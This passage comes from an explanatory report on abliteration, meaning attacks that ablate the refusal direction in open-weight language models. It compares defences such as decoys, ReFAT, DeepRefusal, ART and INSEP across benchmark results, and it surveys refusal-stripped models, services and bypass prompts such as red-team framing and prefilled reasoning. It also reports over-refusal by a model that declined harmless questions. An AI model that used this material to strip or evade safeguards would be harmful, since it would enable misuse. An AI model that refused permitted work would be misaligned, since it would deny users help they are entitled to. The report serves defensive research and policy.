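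Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on how closely the attacker's direction can match refusal. For a single direction, let D be the size of the decoy in the difference of averages, ρ the size of everything else, and ρ_R the part of ρ that carries refusal. If D is greater than ρ, the overlap is at most

ρ_R / (D − ρ)

In the example this is 1/9, or 0.11, and the actual overlap is 0.10. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because a small share of a large activation can cancel the whole refusal signal, as it did for (1, 10). The experiments are therefore better evidence here than the theorem.

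Decoys kept the success rate of ordinary ablation below 10% in six model families. They are part of the weights, so an attacker can't leave them out, as they could with steering software. Attempts to find and disable the rewired neurons only partly restored the attack. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence. If the original is already public, the attacker can strip refusal from that copy instead, so this kind of defence has to be added before the first release.

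### Training refusal to survive ablation

Other defenders simulate ablation during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) is the basis for several later methods. It estimates a refusal direction from the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and recomputes it as the model changes. On a random share of training steps, it ablates this direction in some layers and trains the model to refuse. A model that relies only on the ablated direction will do badly on those steps, so training favours other ways of refusing.

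DeepRefusal, the method of Xie and colleagues, computes the direction once and keeps it fixed. It then ablates the direction at random layers and tokens:

h′ = h − QM(r·h)r

Q is 1 if the method has selected the layer and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the token. Each is 1 with probability p. At the recommended p = 0.5, a given token at a given layer loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. On some examples the model must also refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so it learns to stop partway through. Ordinary conversations in the training data preserve the model's other abilities.

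When the attack targeted the refusal direction, the defence reduced its success rate from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to 0% on Gemma-7B. On Llama-2-7B the rate fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%, so the "approximately 95%" reduction Xie and colleagues claim does not hold for this attack on every model.

Training on the same examples without ablation left the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B at 77.7%, so most of the protection came from simulating the attack. In a separate set of runs, raising the amount of ablation from p = 0.3 to p = 0.5 cut the success rate from 73.5% to 3.3%. But the model refused more harmless requests as p rose, from 20% with no ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

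Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and the attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the model was often trained to keep refusing without a direction it didn't need for refusal.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests defences meant to stop attackers from training harmful behaviour into an open model. One of them, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's general performance. Abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning, succeeded on 73% of harmful requests to a Llama-3.1-8B model with SEAM, compared with 85% without it.

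Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), repeats four steps:

1. It computes a refusal direction at every layer from harmful and safe responses.
2. It tries abliterating each layer and keeps the edit that makes harmful responses most likely.
3. On this edited copy of the model, it works out which weight changes would make harmful responses less likely.
4. It applies those changes to the unedited model, along with others that keep safe responses likely.

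On Gemma-3-1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on an otherwise undefended model. When the attacker also forced the model to open its reply cooperatively, the rate fell from 96% to 67%. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration success fell from 99% to 65%. ART also raised the Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%.

These are large reductions, but an attack that works half the time is still serious. However, the scoring favours the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues normally try many edits and count a request as a success if any edit works. In one test of the SEAM model, the full search of 96 edits succeeded on 93% of requests, while the single edit that did best on a validation set succeeded on 8%. The five best edits together reached 90%, so an attacker doesn't need the full search, but a person who releases one modified model can use only one edit.

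### Hiding the signal that the attack measures

Extended refusal, another defence in the survey by Brugere and colleagues, spreads refusal over more token positions. This helps against a global vector only if it also changes the direction of refusal or makes that direction harder to estimate from one token. The developers tested extended refusal against ablation on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, but did not compare it with any other defence.

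INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the direction that the attacker estimates. For each request, let p = h·r be the activation's component along that direction. If U is a set of harmful requests and S a set of harmless ones, their separability is

d = (E_U[p] − E_S[p])² / (Var_U[p] + Var_S[p])

where E is the average over a set and Var is the variance. The numerator measures the gap between the two averages and the denominator measures the spread within each set. Shrinking all the activations reduces both by the same factor, so the model can't lower d that way.

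At each training step, INSEP draws a batch of harmful and harmless requests and picks those easiest to separate. It computes r from them and adjusts a small set of extra weights to reduce d. The other parts of the objective train the model to reproduce its original refusals and answers to harmless requests, and to refuse after a cooperative opening. To satisfy all these objectives at once, the model has to base refusal on something that the difference of averages does not capture.

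At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, training shrank the gap between the two sets' averages from 2.13 to 0.09, while the typical spread within each set grew from 0.39 to 1.33. Assuming the two sets have equal spread, separability fell from about 15 to about 0.002.

The model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A different direction, which accounts for how the activations vary within each set of requests, separated the two sets almost perfectly. Ablating that direction didn't break refusal either. The harm score was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.032 for the usual direction. Brugere and colleagues found that the different direction separated the sets even at the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably tracks a request's topic rather than the decision to refuse.

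Training on refusals and reducing separability both contributed substantially to the protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, harm after ablation was 0.801 for the undefended model, 0.381 for the method without the part of the objective that reduces separability, and 0.052 for the complete method.

### Seven defences and five attacks

Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six published defences on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Besides ReFAT, ART and latent adversarial training, these were:

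- **Circuit Breakers**, which trains the model to divert the activations that lead to harmful answers.
- **Booster**, a defence against harmful fine-tuning.
- **AMRA**, which replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them.

The researchers trained each defence themselves, with three random seeds per model. Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first removes the direction given by the difference of averages, and the second removes the same direction but adds an offset. The third removes several local directions, and the fourth, a public tool called Heretic, automatically searches for an effective edit. The fifth attack forces the model to begin its answer cooperatively. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

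The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B under three of the attacks. The last column is the share of answers that were coherent.

| Defence | Difference of averages | Several local directions | Heretic | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 99.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.797 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 99.0% |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 98.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 86.5% |
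| Booster | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 98.6% |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 97.8% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 100.0% |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 53.8% |

Measured robustness depends considerably on the attack, as it did for Gemma 4 in the comparison of releases. ART looks strong against ordinary ablation but much weaker against Heretic.

AMRA had the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent, and the harm classifier counts incoherent text as safe. Other models avoided answering. Models trained with ART sometimes said they did not understand clear requests, and on Llama-3.2-1B only 67% of ART's answers were direct. Latent adversarial training scored 0.003 under ablation on Llama-3.2-1B, but the trained model refused about 87% of harmless requests.

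To penalise such failures, Brugere and colleagues combine the results into one score:

(1 − H) × min(C, A, 1 − R) × min(1, K/K₀)

H is the average harm over the five attacks, C the share of answers that are coherent, A the share that directly address the question, and R the share of harmless requests refused. K and K₀ are the MMLU scores with and without the defence. For AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B, the score is about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47. INSEP scored 0.86 and ART 0.61.

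INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. When scored on only the strongest attack against each model, it still came first on seven, but Circuit Breakers narrowly beat it on Mistral-7B.

INSEP's own developers ran this comparison, and they used the other defences' published default settings, which may not suit every model. Searching 100 settings for each method on Qwen2.5-7B raised the score of Circuit Breakers from 0.46 to 0.76 and that of AMRA from 0.42 to 0.74. Poor settings therefore caused much of the gap, although both methods still scored below INSEP at its defaults. INSEP also trains against forced openings, one of the five attacks, but it still had the highest average score when Brugere and colleagues left that attack out.

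Kuo and colleagues report another case in which a defence resisted attack but damaged the model. On one benchmark, abliteration of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 85% of requests without a defence and 26% with TAR, a defence against fine-tuning. But TAR lowered the model's MMLU score before any attack from 68.0% to 47.4%.

### Why ReFAT's results disagree

ReFAT trains models specifically to resist ablation, but in the Qwen2.5-7B test it lowered harm only from 0.801 to 0.734. On a publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B, however, Muhamed and colleagues found that ordinary ablation succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model.

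Part of the difference may come from broken output. After ablation in the first round of Muhamed and colleagues' repeated attack, the ReFAT model scored 2.46 out of 10 for conversational quality, while the undefended model scored 7.89 before any attack. They conclude that this collapse partly explains ReFAT's low attack success rate. Even without an attack, the ReFAT model answered only 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 95% for the undefended model.

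How well ReFAT works also seems to depend heavily on the model. When Muhamed and colleagues trained other models with it, ablation succeeded 0% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B, 8.4% on Qwen3-8B and 57.6% on Mistral-7B. Against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded 0% of the time on Yi and 77.6% on Qwen3, so a developer can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

The benchmark's version of ReFAT may also have been a poor reproduction. Averaged over all eight models, harm after ablation was 0.643 with ReFAT and 0.455 with no defence. ReFAT trains models to withstand ablation, so it would be surprising if it really made them that much more vulnerable, and Brugere and colleagues did not use a released version. I would treat 0.734 more as evidence that ReFAT is hard to reproduce than as a measure of how well it can work.

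### Attackers who recompute the direction

All the weight-editing attacks in the benchmark measure directions on the defended model, so they are partly adaptive. A more determined attacker can ablate one direction, measure the remaining difference between harmful and harmless requests, ablate that too, and repeat. Muhamed and colleagues ran up to eight rounds of this on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judges for ordinary ablation and Heretic.

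| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Worst of up to eight rounds | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% |

RepBend is another training method that reshapes a model's internal representations. The decoy figure for repeated rounds comes from a version with more varied decoys than the one used for the other two columns. These decoys are individually weaker, and together they hide a single direction less well than one strong decoy does.

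Every defence that had nearly stopped ordinary ablation failed on more than half of the requests when the attacker repeated the measurement and ablation. The repeated attack also damaged the models, and by the eighth round conversational quality was 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10 for three of the defences and 4.0 for ReFAT.

Xie and colleagues found another sign that some defences only hide the direction. On Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers, ablating the direction succeeded 1.2% of the time when it was measured on the defended model and 48% of the time when it was measured on the original model. The defended model must still have depended on something close to the old direction, but an attacker could no longer find it by measuring that model. With DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B, both attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

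Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the exact form of ordinary ablation used to test it. Against latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues report a 91% attack success rate, while Muhamed and colleagues report 6.8%. Xie and colleagues select the single most effective direction, whereas Muhamed and colleagues use a separate direction for each layer. The studies also differ in their judges and requests, and may have used different versions of the defended model. Heretic succeeded on 82% of requests to the model that Muhamed and colleagues tested, so the 6.8% result does not show that the model was generally robust.

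In a harder test of INSEP on Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who computed the direction from requests unlike those in INSEP's training data still got a harm score of only 0.033. An attacker who also searched the last five token positions raised worst-case harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133.

Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model. Such an attacker doesn't need harmful and harmless requests to have different average activations. Gradient descent can instead find a vector by its effect on the model's answer, as it did for the vectors trained on a single example. INSEP removes the difference in averages, but the model still refuses, so something in its activations must still lead to refusal. An optimiser could search for that directly.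 Across the eight models, the most effective attack on INSEP on average was removing several local directions, but it scored only 0.113.

None of these defences protects against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.717 for harm with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. ART on its own made no difference to fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 50% to 43% and that of abliteration from 83% to 67%.

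## Refusal-stripped models in circulation

Anyone who strips refusal from an open model can publish the result, and many people have. Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open models, lists thousands of these stripped models, and a company has sold access to a very large one since late summer 2026. Most are abliterated, meaning the edit is written permanently into the weights.

### Counts of modified models

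Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. Models stripped of their guardrails by other methods were less common, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives a newer figure of more than 6,500 for July. That figure also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so it doesn't mean that people added 500 abliterated models in two months. The wider labels can also cover quite different edits. For example, in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), Multiverse Computing announced versions of two models that answer questions on censored topics but, the company says, still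 refuse harmful requests.

Automation probably explains much of the growth. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the editing tool Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own claims, but the newspaper also tried Heretic and removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

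A tenfold increase in two years is good evidence that the attack takes few resources and that people use it. It is much weaker evidence of how many working models or users there are. One edit can appear several times in different file formats, and nobody has to test a model before uploading it. Weidmann's figures come to about 3,700 downloads per model, but people can download a model repeatedly or never run it.

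The counts also leave out models that people edit but don't share, and steering vectors applied while a model runs. Someone who steers an ordinary copy of Llama has no modified model to upload, so the popularity of abliteration is poor evidence of how common run-time steering is.

### Whether the copies work

Some of the published models comply with dangerous requests. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested a modified Gemma 3, which answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. These tests don't give a success rate for the thousands of other models.

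Many refusal-stripped copies may be worse than the originals at other tasks. *Возвращение еретика. Как работает новый метод расцензурирования LLM* (2026), an article in the Russian hacking magazine Xakep, describes abliterated models from two well-known Hugging Face accounts as noticeably less intelligent than the originals, with errors that build up as a conversation gets longer. It adds that models with 70 billion parameters or more are damaged less by the edit than the small ones people run at home.

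This seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who found little loss on standard tests in most of their edited models. Both findings could be right, because those tests mostly use short questions and could miss errors that accumulate in a long conversation, and hobbyists may edit less carefully than researchers. The comparison of older and newer releases also found one public version of Olmo 3.1 that refused almost nothing and kept its average capability.

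### Who uses them

People can run an open model offline on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they ask. The evidence of misuse is therefore anecdotal. WXXI News mentions X users who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. It also cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum where somebody recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

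These cases show that people with harmful aims are interested in such models, but not that a model gave anyone useful help or that the person couldn't have obtained that help elsewhere. People have also used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence, so the harm added by stripping refusal would be hard to measure even with complete records of use.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about their encouragement. Some respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, and he fears the effect on a person with nobody else to talk to. A benchmark that scores the accuracy of instructions would not measure this risk.

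These models also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann sees AI models as tools, like search engines, and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument doesn't depend on the models being harmless.

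### A service built on GLM-5.3

On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company used orthogonalisation, another name for abliteration. Customers query the model through a web browser or an API, so they don't need to know how to edit a model or have the hardware to run one.

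The company markets the service for work such as offensive security and agent testing. One of its founders says defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms agree that such models are useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also lists content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and government contractors as intended customers.

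Part of the demand for these models comes from over-refusal. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. Wright accepts that excessive refusal is a problem but calls it reckless to respond by removing the safeguards altogether. That judgment seems right for a service open to the public, but less clearly right for one that checks who its customers are.

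A spokesperson for Abliteration said its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. But Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that when TechCrunch tested the service, it agreed to write code to steal passwords from a browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The article also covers the October launch of a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

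### How much abliteration adds to GLM-5.3

Anthropic made its own abliterated GLM-5.3 to find out how easily someone could misuse the model. The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. That is nearly 900 times the $5 that Arditi and colleagues gave as an upper limit for a 70-billion-parameter model. The cost depends on the model and on how thoroughly the attacker searches for a good edit, but a small company or a criminal group could still afford $4,400.

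After the edit, the model refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a refusal rate of 6%, which is the average of those three figures. Before the edit, GLM-5.3 had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. The edited version did as well as the original on science tests and scored only a few per cent lower on some cybersecurity tests.

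Simple techniques that leave the weights unchanged also got past the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, a prompt that presented the task as a red-team exercise, in which testers play the part of attackers, worked 64% of the time. Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked 100% of the time. Abliteration's success rate was only 8 percentage points higher than that of writing the beginning of the reasoning, but its practical advantage is that people who receive the edited model don't need a technique for bypassing the safeguards.

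*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the official GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated cyberattack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, so there was no refusal to remove on these tasks. The model completed three of them at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open model. The model's ability to carry out an attack probably matters more here than whether anyone has stripped its refusals. The agent study by Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues likewise found that removing refusal left the ability to finish harmful tasks largely intact.

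Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, thinks it likely that state and non-state actors will use models like it to cause real harm. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its measurements wrong, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities very highly among open models. Anthropic's prediction of harm is less well supported than the refusal rates it measured.

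### Closed models

The press coverage and the company and government assessments describe no case of anyone using a steering vector against a deployed closed model. Kumari (2026) explains in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic gives customers only controlled access to Claude, so they have no weights to edit. People have bypassed the safeguards of closed models by means other than steering, such as disguising a harmful request as a poem.

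The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a company would have to notice the attack and then disclose it. But an intruder who could add a steering vector on the company's server might prefer to copy the weights. The more likely danger is still that an operator's own steering accidentally weakens the model, as in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

Even so, keeping the weights closed may only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

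### What hosts can still do

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a modified model, hide it from search or restrict who may download it. These measures would mainly deter people who don't know where else to look. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that many others remained in November 2026. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available in case platforms take down abliterated models.

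Hugging Face's record with image tools suggests that written bans achieve little. Its content policy forbids sexual images made without consent, and the site removed some tools for making them after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many still online. Enforcement was weak even for tools that ran on Hugging Face's own servers. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the non-profit AI Forensics audited such applications and found that only 3% had any moderation of their output.

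Abliterated text models are harder to police than these image tools, because a security researcher and a criminal may download the same file. GitHub faces this problem with Heretic. GitHub forbids content that directly supports active attacks, but it permits source code that could help someone develop malware, because such code has educational value.

A company that runs a modified model for its customers has more control, because it can check their identity, filter requests and answers with separate software, keep records and close accounts. Abliteration offers a moderation layer, but customers set their own rules, and the company had no robust identity checks at launch. It also advertises that it retains no data by default. This protects customers' privacy, but leaves the company little to examine when somebody reports misuse.

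These controls matter most for very large models. A cheap laptop can run a small abliterated model, but Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed. Most people who want to use a stripped version will therefore need a host, so hosts can limit access to stripped versions of the most capable open models, but only if they act together. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* already advertises access to abliterated GLM-5.3 from several providers, with automatic switching between them, so closing one would barely affect its customers.

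Developers have more options before release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, during which it worked with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A delay gives defenders time to prepare but can't stop anyone from editing the weights after release.

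Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Developers can train a model to resist ablation, but none of these defences stops someone who fine-tunes the model.

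Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse, because removing refusal can't supply information the model never learned. Early research suggests that filtering out material on biological weapons makes harmful answers less frequent. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns that filtering could also leave a model unable to recognise when someone is using it for harm. Filtering is also less suitable for cybersecurity, where much of the knowledge needed for an attack is also needed for defence.

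### Government action

US officials have mostly watched demonstrations and run tests. In late April 2026, House members saw abliterated models in use at an event hosted by NCITE, and Representative Andy Ogles said it was frightening how readily available they were. CAISI has evaluated two GLM models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the earlier one was probably the most capable open model at its release and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

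Neither the Trump administration's safety-check scheme nor the agreement that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 restricts abliteration. Under the scheme, introduced in August, large US developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release, but open-source models are exempt. In early September, Wright found no other federal policy that required developers to build in particular safeguards. The agreement, signed later that month, relies on the companies to police themselves.

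Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. A law aimed at companies like Abliteration would be easier to enforce than one aimed at downloads, since a company has an address and customers. The UK has set a partial precedent by passing a law against distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, though the law has not yet taken effect. A similar ban on stripped language models would have to define which uses or sellers it covers, because these models can also do legitimate security work, while the deepfake tools have a single, obvious purpose.
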